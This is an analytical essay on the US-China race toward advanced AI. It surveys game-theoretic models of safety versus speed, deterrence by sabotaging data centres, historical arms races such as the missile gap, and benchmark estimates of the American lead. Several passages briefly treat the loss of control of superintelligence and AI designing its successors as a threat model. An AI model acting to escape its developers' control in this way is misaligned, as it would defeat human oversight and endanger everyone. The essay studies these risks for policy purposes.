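If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses a safety level of s = x / (en − e + 1), so weak teams take the most risks. If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the best team wins, and its safety level is Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. If it were any safer, the runner-up would find it worthwhile to drop its own precautions and overtake it. Two equally capable teams would take no precautions.

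When μ is 2, capability can vary by twice as much as a team could gain by abandoning safety, and the formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

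Race framing affects enmity (e) more directly than any other part of this model. A Treasury secretary who thinks nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead is close to assuming that e is 1. Armstrong and colleagues thought governments and companies could lower enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging their projects.

Adding teams has a less consistent effect than the table suggests. When skill matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams makes a disaster less likely, because a weak and reckless team is less likely to win. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) modeled firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety, and found that splitting the same resources among more firms shifts effort towards speed and makes disaster more likely if AGI arrives. Above a certain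 market size, firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. This is a problem for two-state models, because American companies are also racing each other.

The finding about information surprised Armstrong and colleagues, and it partly depends on how they treated luck. In their model, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let the weaker of two states win sometimes and added a number, m, for how decisive a lead is. A state ahead by 0.2 points wins 55% of the time if m is 1 and 98% if m is 20. Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because giving up a little safety greatly increases a state's chance of winning.

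When rival states learn each other's capabilities, they may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and drop their precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when races are highly decisive. They expect a race to be decisive when the technology is a new version of an existing one, and less so when developers must search widely for an idea that works. AI companies both improve existing technology and search for new ideas, so it is hard to say whether published rankings of American and Chinese models make the competition safer.

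A close race can be safer than one in which a country is somewhat behind. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race over time in which the country that is behind can wait until it understands the technology or gamble by using it early. A country that is very far behind, or not very hostile to the leader, waits. A hostile country that is only somewhat behind cuts corners, because that is its one chance to win. The shared danger falls if it catches up. Hatz highlights another result of this work, that safety research can increase risk because a government that thinks a technology has become safer may deploy it sooner.

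These results complicate the argument that a lead gives a country time to be careful. The leader may well use the time that way, while the country behind it becomes more reckless. One remedy is for the leader to offer something in return for restraint. Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the lagging country gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. Under some conditions both sides do better by keeping the pact, so nobody has to enforce it.

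### When a catastrophe could outweigh the prize

Armstrong and colleagues scored every outcome from 0 for a disaster to 1 for a team's own success. Later researchers gave catastrophe a separate loss, which can exceed the value of winning. In their models, the case for racing depends heavily on how governments judge the danger.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, consider two identical countries that choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. The country that builds AGI first gets A and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. Both countries pay a cost, c, if either accelerates. They face a prisoner's dilemma if

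(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and a coordination game if c is larger. Suppose that coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and a country that keeps to the baseline against an accelerating rival has a 25% chance of being first. Accelerating then gains a country 0.25 × 8, or 2 points. If the shared cost is below 2, both countries accelerate. If it is 4, each does better to hold back as long as it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same, as in the simple game above.

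Despite the report's title, the race is a prisoner's dilemma only for some values of c, which Abraham and colleagues don't estimate. They also treat it as certain that exactly one country will build AGI, and assume that both governments agree about the benefits and dangers. Their baseline is a slower route to AGI, so the model doesn't cover an agreement to stop. The shared cost is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so holding back alone is pointless, as the simple game shows.

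In the repeated version of the model, countries choose between caution and haste in every round until somebody builds AGI. In ordinary repeated games, players can keep a bargain by threatening to punish anyone who breaks it. AGI weakens this threat because its arrival ends the game. If the chance of AGI is 1% per round, the benefits countries receive before it arrives count 99 times as much as a single round's benefits. If the chance is 50%, they count only as much as one round's. Cooperation is therefore easier while AGI seems distant, provided that two careful countries earn more in the meantime than two hasty ones. That condition is doubtful, since faster development also brings better products sooner. Punishment also requires each country to know when the other has broken the bargain. Knowing this helps cooperation, even when knowing a rival's capability makes a race more dangerous.

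*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, responds to the claim that an agreement would make sense only if the chance of doom were well over 50%. It estimates the threshold from the value of winning, W, and the harm from doom, D. If the rival holds back, building superintelligence is a bad bet once the chance of doom exceeds W / (W + D). When doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%, a figure that Amodei and Musk have both said is within the range they consider realistic. For a government that thinks doom would be only as bad as winning would be good, the threshold is 50%, so the disagreement is about values as well as probabilities.

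The harm from losing doesn't appear in that formula, so the prospect of a Chinese victory, however frightening, can't turn this assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. But greater harm from losing does raise the amount of trust a government needs before it holds back. Suppose a government values winning at 10, losing at -10 and doom at -100, and the chance of doom is 20%. It should hold back when it thinks its rival is more than 40% likely to do so. If it values losing at -30 instead, that threshold rises to 57%. Officials who dwell on how terrible it would be to lose therefore make restraint harder, even if everyone would still prefer mutual restraint.

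Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow one state to be ahead. Each state either pauses, which they assume carries no risk, or races, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins. They measure the harm from a catastrophe, C, as a multiple of the value of a safe win. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give two thresholds. If C is below about 1.6, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each will pause if it trusts the other to pause. Above 8.9, each pauses even if the other races. When the technology is more uncertain or the winner's advantage is smaller, the thresholds fall, so a smaller C can be enough for states to pause.

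When C is 2, two equal states could both pause if they trusted each other. If one has a lead large enough to win 88% of the time when both behave alike, only the leader pauses. It does so whatever the other state does, because it will probably win anyway. The laggard races because this raises its chance of winning from 12% to about 38%. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome subversion. The overall chance of catastrophe is about 6%, compared with 15% in an all-out race, so a supporter of American leadership could fairly count it as an improvement. But the lead isn't secure, and the leader gives up much of its advantage by being careful.

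The model's weakest assumption is that if both states pause, one of them still wins and its superintelligence never causes a disaster. A real moratorium would postpone the prize for both sides, perhaps for decades, and nobody knows how to make superintelligence perfectly safe. Roussel and colleagues also treat each country as a single decision-maker, although they acknowledge that presidents with four-year terms may care more about the next election than about the country's long-term interest.

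### The Manhattan trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions behind a national race to superintelligence are reasons not to race. Advocates of a race assume that the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. If so, a rival will see an American project as a threat to its existence and may attack before the project is finished.

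Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid a serious risk of war. The first is that the rival doesn't realise how important superintelligence is, but then it wouldn't be racing and the United States would have no reason to hurry. The second is that the project stays secret, which is unlikely because it would use so much energy, equipment and skilled labour. The third is that the rival expects to win, but then the race must be very close and the leader has no spare time for safety. Spying doesn't solve the problem, because the rival keeps up if it works and has more reason to attack if it fails.

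They make a similar argument about losing control. A country could gain a decisive advantage only if AI improved so fast that others had no time to respond. But its own engineers would then have little time to learn how to control each new system, and a system they failed to control could defeat the world's armies. Even a system that obeyed its owners would endanger democracy at home. The assumption that makes winning so valuable therefore makes all of these dangers worse.

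They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that the other will. The result depends on the payoffs, and someone who expects a quick and controllable American victory would choose different ones.

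Another of their examples shows how the decision to build superintelligence depends on a government's beliefs about the risks. The United States is about to build it and believes there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead, which it considers equally disastrous. A government that cares only about survival will go ahead, because 10% is less than 20%. If an inspection agreement cut that 20% chance to 5%, the same government would stop.

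Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about inspection because they expect a superintelligence project to be separate from the rest of the economy and easy to distinguish from civilian AI. That was reasonable to expect of a new Manhattan Project, but companies now build AI differently. Civilians and armed forces use the same models, as the Maven system shows, and the data centres that train them also run them for customers. Their criticism is also directed only at people who expect a decisive advantage, and it is weaker against someone who wants a lead of a year or two for bargaining and deterrence.

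### Deterrence by sabotage

Countries that can't trust each other to hold back might still do so out of fear. Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Wang (founder of the data company Scale AI) base their proposal for "mutual assured AI malfunction" on this idea. They think any country making a bid for superintelligence would expose itself to sabotage, and that this already discourages such bids. A rival could begin with spying and covert interference in training, then move to open cyberattacks on power or cooling systems, and finally bomb the data centres. To keep the threat stable, they want governments to make clear how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and allow some inspection. As Hatz notes, they combine deterrence with efforts to make American AI more competitive and to keep dangerous systems away from terrorists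 and other rogue actors.

The proposal borrows from nuclear deterrence, in which a nuclear power deters an attack by threatening to retaliate afterwards. But a country that waited until its rival had superintelligence might be unable to retaliate, so it would have to act before the rival finished building it.

In the basic game above, a state scores 4 points by racing alone and 3 if it holds back too. If successful sabotage would leave it with nothing, the threat deters it only when sabotage has more than a 25% chance of succeeding. A rival with a 60% chance of noticing the project in time and a 50% chance of then stopping it has a 30% chance of success, which is just enough to deter the state. If the chance of noticing falls to 40%, the chance of success falls to 20%, and the state again scores higher on average by racing.

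Detection is difficult because the important changes happen inside computers. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't distinguish a company training a better chatbot from one whose AI has begun to design its own successors. The second activity might need no new buildings. A government that acted on the first warning signs could end up attacking ordinary commercial research, but if it waited for proof, it might be too late. Spies inside the companies would help, but a country that feared sabotage would work hard to keep them out.

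Even a rival that knows what is happening may be unable to stop it. Rendall and colleagues think it is unclear whether cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's AI programme. A damaged training run can be restarted from a saved copy, and a country can spread its computing across many sites. Bombing would do more lasting harm while AI depends on huge data centres, but governments can protect their projects with better security and underground facilities. The proposal depends on governments choosing to remain vulnerable, which is a demanding condition because the same defences would also protect them against theft.

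Sabotage may also become routine rather than remain a threat. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China in a single round and finds that each does best to sabotage the other, although both economies would grow faster if they cooperated. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or the option of a pre-emptive strike makes the rivalry worse. In the other RAND model, by contrast, repetition can give countries a reason to keep a bargain. Cooperation becomes possible in Root's model only when he adds growing risks that threaten both countries.

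The greatest danger is that an attack on a data centre could start a war. Katzke and Futerman think a country might accept this risk if it believed it could keep the fighting limited. Having cyberattacks and conventional missiles as options could make an attack more likely, because leaders would see them as less provocative than nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about the race to powerful AI in which countries that were behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict.

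How much risk a government would accept depends on how badly it wants to avoid losing. Suppose that sabotaging a rival would restore mutual restraint, worth 3 points to the government, unless it led to a war, worth −20. If losing the race is worth 0, the government should sabotage its rival only if the chance of war is below 13%. If losing is worth −10, it should do so even if the chance is 56%. A rival will take a threat of sabotage more seriously from a government that fears losing more, and that government is also much more likely to carry it out.

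## What past weapons competitions show

Modellers have to guess how much a government would risk to avoid losing a race. History offers some evidence, because governments have often believed that a rival was ahead in some weapon and had to decide what to do about it. A case history can show that officials badly misjudged a rival or that a lead vanished at least once, but not how often such things happen. There have been few great weapons competitions, and writers choose among them knowing how each turned out. They can support the view that technological leads win wars with British radar in 1940, or dispute it with Vietnam.

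AI also differs from the weapons in these cases because private companies develop it and sell it to the public. Hatz argues that comparisons with nuclear weapons can still be useful, partly because finding out why an old policy wouldn't work for AI is instructive.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans concluded that Soviet missiles would soon outnumber their own. The joint estimates of the U.S. intelligence agencies changed as follows.

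| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBMs or launchers | Period covered |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500 possible | Between mid-1960 and mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 probable | Mid-1961 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | Mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | September 1961 |

Even the last estimate was too high. By 1963 the agencies had concluded that the Soviet Union had deployed its first ICBM model at only four launchers, all at one site, according to the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963). The gap was in America's favour. Greg Thielmann, a former intelligence official, writes in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* that the United States never had fewer ICBMs in the field than the Soviet Union during these years.

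The CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970), an internal review by the intelligence officer Howard Stoertz, explains why the estimates were wrong. American analysts could monitor Soviet missile tests, but they couldn't search such a large country for launch sites, so they didn't take a lack of evidence for launchers to mean there were none. They assumed that Soviet leaders would build about as many missiles as they could, because the missiles seemed so valuable. But Soviet leaders had apparently decided in about 1958 to make only a few of the cumbersome first model and wait for a better one. Sherman Kent, who ran the office that drafted the estimates, wrote in February 1961 that the evidence on deployment was so poor that his analysts would have preferred to give no numbers, but they gave them anyway because the weapon was so important.

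People also misused the numbers. Until January 1960, Thielmann notes, the estimates described how many missiles the Soviet Union could deploy, and critics of the administration compared this with how many the United States planned to deploy. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". Spy satellites began to correct it in August 1960, but analysts had no definitive proof until late 1961, according to Day's *Of myths and missiles*. The satellites did confirm the threat from shorter-range missiles. The Soviet Union had some 250 to 300 launchers for these in September 1961, most within reach of Europe, according to the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

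The armed services disagreed about the number of Soviet ICBMs in a way that matched their interests. The Air Force, which operated America's ICBMs, had predicted 200 for mid-1961, while the CIA had predicted 150 and the Army and Navy 50, according to *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). When the other agencies cut their figure to between 10 and 25, the Air Force insisted on about 50 and forecast 250 for mid-1963. The actual number in October 1963 was probably between 105 and 120. The Air Force requested 600 of its own Minuteman missiles and none of the Navy's submarine-launched Polaris missiles, while the Navy requested 160 Polarises, according to a table of 1961 budget requests in the National Security Archive.

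John F. Kennedy also gained, having campaigned for president in 1960 on the claim that the country was falling behind. Soon after taking office, he ordered ten more Polaris submarines and 150 more Minutemen, according to Time's *Defense*. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minutemen and 656 missiles on 41 submarines, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara said in his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967). It may not have needed the Minutemen. Budget director Kermit Gordon wrote in his December 1963 *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson* that, according to McNamara's own analysis, American forces could inflict enough damage under expected conditions to deter a Soviet attack without a single Minuteman.

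The false estimate can't explain this whole build-up, because most of it came after the government corrected the estimate in September 1961. McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, recalled in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* (1986) that the Air Force wanted far more Minutemen than McNamara thought the country needed. When the estimate was corrected, the missiles already had a production line and supporters in Congress, and they kept both afterward.

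### Who benefits from a threat

In *Myths of Empire* (1991), the political scientist Jack Snyder argues that great powers often pursue aggressive policies that leave them less secure because some groups, such as armed services and arms makers, gain a great deal from expansion or military preparations, while everyone else shares the cost. These groups are well organised and often know more about foreign threats than the public does, which makes their claims hard to check. They agree to back one another's projects and justify the resulting policies as necessary for national security. Politicians, the public and sometimes the groups themselves come to believe this justification, so it can persist after it stops serving the groups' interests.

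The Air Force in 1960 fits much of this description. It had secret evidence and technical experts, and it stood to gain if the Soviet threat looked larger. But there is little sign that it lied. In WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, McNamara said that the Air Force had misread the data and hadn't meant to mislead anybody. Thielmann thinks it is hard to reach firm conclusions about motives. The CIA, which didn't buy missiles, also overestimated, predicting 150 when the true number was about four. Self-interest may explain why the Air Force's estimate was further off than the Navy's, but a shortage of evidence and the shock of Sputnik account for much of the error they shared.

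Rendall and colleagues see a resemblance to AI, because much of the lobbying about a race with China comes from technology companies, which have inside information and an interest in competitive policies. The comparison works better for claims about the companies' own technology than for claims about China. An American AI company knows much more than the public about its unreleased models, but it may know little more about Chinese plans than an outside specialist does.

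Officials can also underestimate a rival. In 1963 the intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have between 400 and 700 ICBM launchers by mid-1969. By October 1972 it had an estimated 1,527, according to a declassified paper published by The Black Vault, and the American lead in ICBMs was gone. The missile gap is therefore a reason to ask for evidence about a rival's programme, but it does not show that every warning is exaggerated.

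### Three American leads

In 1970 the United States began deploying missiles that carried several warheads, each aimed at a different target. These multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs, gave it a lead of about five years. The 1972 arms agreement with the Soviet Union limited the number of missile launchers but not the warheads on each missile, which suited the United States, then the only country with MIRVs.

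The American advantage in missiles with multiple warheads (MIRVs) became a danger once the Soviet Union caught up. Suppose an attacker needs two warheads to be reasonably sure of destroying a missile in its underground silo. If each of the attacker's missiles carries one warhead, it uses up two missiles for every one it destroys, so striking first leaves it worse off. If each carries ten, a single missile can destroy five. Soviet missiles were larger than American ones and could carry more warheads. The Soviet Union eventually deployed 308 of its heaviest type, the SS-18, with up to ten warheads each, or almost three for each of the 1,054 American ICBM silos. In the late 1970s, American politicians worried about a "window of vulnerability". Henry Kissinger, who had helped negotiate the 1972 agreement, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about what a world with MIRVs would be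 like.

The Soviet Union might have developed MIRVs whatever the United States did, and American submarines could still have retaliated after a surprise attack. But the United States was in the best position to propose a ban while it was ahead, when a ban looked least attractive.

Vietnam is the usual example of superior technology failing to achieve a political aim. The United States dropped more than three times as many tons of bombs on Indochina as it had in the Second World War. In a programme called Igloo White, aircraft scattered sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, North Vietnam's supply route through Laos. Computers in Thailand used the signals to predict where trucks would be, and other aircraft bombed those places. The North Vietnamese learned to fool the sensors and kept the supplies moving. In 1971 a Senate subcommittee noted that the Air Force claimed to have hit far more trucks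 in a year than the American embassy thought existed in all of North Vietnam.

The Joint History Office's official history of the Joint Chiefs of Staff describes the Vietnam War as a "bloody stalemate". The war ended in 1975 when North Vietnam captured Saigon. The United States had also decided not to invade the North, for fear of bringing China into the war, so better equipment was never likely to decide the outcome. Igloo White is still a useful warning about what armed forces choose to count. The number of Iranian targets that American planners selected with Maven in 2026 also measures how quickly a system worked, not what the strikes achieved.

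The Gulf War of 1991 is the best case for technological dominance. Iraq had one of the world's largest armies, much of it dug in to defend occupied Kuwait. The American-led coalition had stealth aircraft, precision bombs, satellite navigation and tanks whose heat-sensing sights could find targets through smoke and blowing sand. It bombed for more than five weeks, then drove the Iraqis out of Kuwait in 100 hours of ground fighting. About 240 of its nearly 800,000 troops died in action. Wars between large armies had seldom been so one-sided, and many American officers concluded that information technology had permanently changed warfare.

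Several things made the Gulf War easier than a war with China would be. Iraq had no nuclear weapons and no ally willing to fight, and it gave the coalition five months to assemble its forces. The coalition also aimed only to free Kuwait, and Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another 12 years.

### Using technology well

Political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in his 1996 article *Victory Misunderstood* that technology alone can't explain the Gulf War. Iraqi units had made basic mistakes. Many piled loose sand around their tanks instead of digging them in, which revealed their positions and did not stop shells, and some posted no lookouts far enough forward to warn of an attack. In Biddle's computer simulations of one tank battle, 73 Easting, American losses rose sharply if the Iraqis avoided their mistakes, and also if the Americans lacked their best equipment. He concluded that advanced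 weapons had allowed a skilled army to punish an unskilled one far more severely than before.

Biddle's *Military Power* (2004) extends the argument to land warfare since 1900. By 1918, armies had learned to survive modern firepower by spreading out, using cover, moving in small groups while artillery kept the enemy's heads down, and defending in depth with reserves behind the front. Biddle calls this the modern system. It is hard to learn, and many armies never manage it. Armies that master it lose relatively little as weapons improve, while the rest become more vulnerable with each new generation.

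He tested the idea on battles in which equipment should have favoured the side that did badly. In March 1918 the Germans broke through British lines with hardly any tanks, on a front where machine guns and artillery had stopped almost every attack for three years. In July 1944 the British attacked near Caen with far more tanks than the Germans and complete control of the air, but a deep, well-prepared defence stopped them within days.

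Thomas Keaney, who helped lead the U.S. Air Force's study of the Gulf air war, replied in 1997 that Biddle gave too little credit to the bombing before the ground attack. A simulation of one battle also can't show what would have happened in the rest of the war. Biddle limits his theory to large land battles, where soldiers can hide in forests, towns and folds in the ground. Ships, aircraft and computer networks have fewer places to hide, and a war over Taiwan would involve all three.

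In 2023 Biddle argued that the war in Ukraine fitted his theory, because attacks had succeeded against thin defences and failed against deep ones, as in earlier wars. Cheap drones have since come to cause most of the casualties, which is harder for him to explain. But both sides have drones, and both still depend on dispersal and concealment to survive them.

Jeffrey Ding makes a similar argument about economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He thinks a country's rise depends mostly on how widely it spreads general-purpose technologies through its economy, which can take decades. This depends less on brilliant inventors than on large numbers of ordinary engineers and technicians who can adapt a technology to each new use. Many other scholars, including George Modelski and William Thompson, have explained the rise of great powers by their dominance of new industries,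 arguing that the country that invents and controls the leading technology earns large profits and pulls ahead.

His evidence comes from three industrial revolutions. In the first, from about 1780, France had better schools for elite engineers, but Britain had more mechanics who could build and maintain machinery, and it mechanised more of its industry. In the second, from about 1870, Germany led in the science-based industries and made most of the world's synthetic dyes, but the United States became the leading economic power. American firms adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries, and by 1907 they were using more than twice as much machinery per worker as their British or German competitors. In the third, Japan took most of the world market for memory chips in the 1980s, and Americans feared that it would overtake them. It never did, partly because American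 companies used computers in more parts of the economy.

Three cases are a small sample, and each has other possible explanations. The economic historian Gavin Wright found in 1990 that American manufactured exports relied heavily on the country's abundant minerals, which would have been an advantage however it trained its engineers. Knowing which country won may also influence which technologies a scholar counts as general-purpose. The theory is about long-term economic growth, so it is of little use for assessing a weapon that could decide a war within months. People who expect an intelligence explosion would add that AI might do the work of Ding's engineers and so spread much faster than electricity did.

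If Ding is right, current figures on adoption are as important as the rankings of frontier models.

### Do arms races lead to war?

The mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker who had driven an ambulance in the First World War, was the first to describe an arms race with equations. In his model, a country's level of armaments, x, changes at the rate

ky − ax + g

where y is its rival's level, k is how strongly it reacts to the rival, a is how strongly the cost holds it back, and g is its underlying grievance. The rival follows the same rule. If the two countries are alike, their armaments settle at g / (a − k), provided that a is larger than k. With a and g both set at 1, they settle at 2 when k is 0.5 and at 10 when k is 0.9. If k reaches 1, they grow without limit. A moderate increase in how strongly each side reacts to the other can therefore have a very large effect. Richardson said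 that his equations described what people would do if they didn't stop to think.

Arms buildups can happen without causing a war, so researchers have looked for a statistical link between the two. Michael Wallace (1979) studied 99 serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1965. War followed 23 of the 28 disputes in which the two sides had been in an arms race, but only 3 of the other 71. This looked like strong evidence that arms races are dangerous.

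Much of the effect Wallace found came from dividing the world wars into pairs of countries, which counted each war many times. When Paul Diehl (1983) counted each war once and measured military build-ups differently, war followed a quarter of the disputes with a mutual build-up, and 10 of the 13 wars in his data began without one. Susan Sample (1997) reconciled some of these results and found that build-ups did make disputes more likely to escalate. Her later work found a much weaker effect after 1945, possibly because nuclear weapons made leaders more cautious.

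All three studies looked only at disputes that had already begun, so they left out any arms race that deterred countries from starting one. Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison (2005) instead identified arms races between long-standing rivals, whether or not a dispute followed. They still found that arms races made both disputes and wars more likely.

Arms races may not have caused the wars that followed them. Governments that expect to fight buy weapons, so the same quarrel can lead to both an arms race and a war. Researchers can compare pairs of countries with similar histories of conflict, but they can't observe what leaders privately expected. Charles Glaser adds that arming is sometimes a country's safest choice, for instance when an aggressor would attack if the country were weaker. A country that arms for this reason might still end up at war, and would then count as evidence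 against arms races in the data.

The years before 1914 show how an arms race could contribute to war. The naval race between Britain and Germany had slowed by 1912, when Germany put more of its money into its army, and the historian David Stevenson gives more weight to the competition on land. Russia was enlarging its army under a programme due for completion in 1917, and some German generals argued that if war was coming, it had better come before then. Bauschard sees the same danger in an overwhelming American lead in AI, which could make China think its chance to act was running out. The German generals also had other reasons for wanting war, so historians still disagree about how much the Russian programme mattered.

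### Why nuclear weapons escaped international control

In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international agency would control uranium and every dangerous nuclear activity, and the United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. As *You Need to Know About the Baruch Plan* explains, it would have kept Moscow from building its own bomb and from using its United Nations veto to block punishment for violations. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

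Hatz summarises two explanations for why the Baruch Plan for international control of nuclear weapons failed. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe (2021) found that great powers seriously discussed such control between 1944 and 1951, and they blame its failure on growing hostility, fears for national sovereignty, secrecy and domestic politics. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) stress that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They contrast it with the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, which became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and both wanted to keep the bomb from others. A proposal on AI that locks in an American lead could fail for the same reason as the Baruch Plan.

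Matthew Rendall's *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) examines why leaders weren't frightened enough of nuclear weapons to agree to control them. Macrosecuritisation is the attempt to persuade all of humanity that something threatens its survival. When the bomb was new, many scientists and politicians believed that it called for international control or even a world government. But President Harry Truman was only half persuaded, and Joseph Stalin seems never to have considered it, as Rendall explains in *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*. By the time most people recognised the danger, armed forces and alliances depended on nuclear weapons, and giving them up had become very difficult. Scholars of technology call this the Collingridge dilemma, because a technology is easiest to control before anyone is sure what harm it will do.

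Rendall also explains why governments have kept the bomb ever since. Nuclear weapons seem to make major wars less frequent, but if deterrence ever fails, the war will be far worse. If the chance of failure is 1% a year, a president in office for four years faces a risk of about 4%, which may seem acceptable in return for peace. Over a century the risk is about 63%, but most of it falls on people who can't vote yet. Every generation of leaders can make the same calculation and reach the same decision. Surveys from the Cold War and later suggest that many Americans and Russians thought they had a sizable chance of dying in a nuclear war, yet most didn't name it as one of their country's biggest problems. Many saw it as a distant danger they could do nothing about.

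His account and Boudreaux's differ on whether a more equal offer could have succeeded in 1946. It might have if unfair terms were the main obstacle. But if Stalin never took arms control seriously, no offer would have worked until something changed his mind about the danger. The evidence can't settle this, because Washington never made a more equal offer.

Rendall thinks the pattern may recur with AI, although many people see superintelligence as a danger that would pass once developers learned to control it. He doubts that they would learn this all at once, or that the solution would last. Each new model might instead carry a small risk and a large reward, so that developers always had a reason to build one more.

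## How the lead is measured

American analysts misjudged the missile race in 1960 because they had too little evidence, whereas people who compare American and Chinese AI must choose among dozens of figures on models, chips, money, electricity, researchers and robots. The United States is ahead on some of these and China on others. Even the lead in models, which should be the easiest to measure, depends on which test an analyst uses and how they convert scores into a lead in months.

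### From a score to a number of months

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many tests, or benchmarks, into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scale gives 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, from August 2025. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. A gap in points can then be converted to time:

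months behind = 12 × (gap in points) / 14

A model 7 points behind is therefore about six months behind.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and it set a record of 174 points, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 scored 157.3, the highest among Chinese models released by early August. The formula converts the 16.7-point gap to about 14 months.

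Another method is to find when American companies had a model about as good as K3. OpenAI's best model in February 2026 scored 156.2 and its best in March scored 158.6, so American companies had reached K3's level eight or nine months before Fable 5.2's release. This estimate is shorter than fourteen months because American progress had sped up. The record rose by 11.5 points in the five months before Fable 5.2's release, about twice the usual pace. The fourteen-month estimate is the time it would take to climb from K3's score to 174 at the usual pace.

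K3 was four or five months behind by both methods when it came out on 16 July. By November, the formula's estimate had roughly tripled and the other method's had nearly doubled, although K3 hadn't changed, so any such figure needs a date. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14.

The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's 90% range for K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7, a difference equal to about four months of progress. Chinese companies have released newer models since early August, including GLM 5.3 from Zhipu AI. If one of them scored higher than K3, each extra point would reduce the formula's estimate of the lead by almost a month.

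### Why other tests give other answers

In April 2026 Stanford University's annual AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, as The Next Web (2026) reported. The figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and pick the one they prefer. In March, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a score of 1,503 and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview had 1,464, a difference of 39 points. But the percentage depends on the scale's zero point, which is arbitrary. If every score were 1,000 points higher, the same two models would be 1.6% apart. A 39-point lead means that people would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. That is a small advantage, though people who ask easy questions may not notice which model is better at hard ones.

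The Next Web contrasts the 2.7% with gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in 2023. The 2023 figures came from different benchmarks with different scales, so the comparison can't show how fast China caught up. Later percentages have similar problems. Bloomberg Intelligence analysts put the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put it at about 3% in October, a month before Fable 5.2 came out.

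The U.S. government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models on cybersecurity, software, mathematics, science and abstract reasoning. It judged DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, to be about eight months behind, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. Epoch's scores support this estimate, since V4 Pro scored just below GPT-5, which was eight and a half months older. The center also called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model so far, but three other Chinese models released that month scored slightly higher on Epoch's index.

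The measured lead can vary even within one kind of work. The testing company Artificial Analysis gives models office tasks involving thousands of files. In its *Kimi K3* (2026), K3 came a close second to Claude Fable 5. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a test of tax work, the best American model passed 10.8% of attempts, the best Chinese model passed 1.6%, and K3 passed none. Surge AI requires a model to meet 95% of the marking criteria, so a model that regularly reached 90% would score zero. The test shows that Chinese models rarely finish this work to a high standard, but it may exaggerate how much worse they are.

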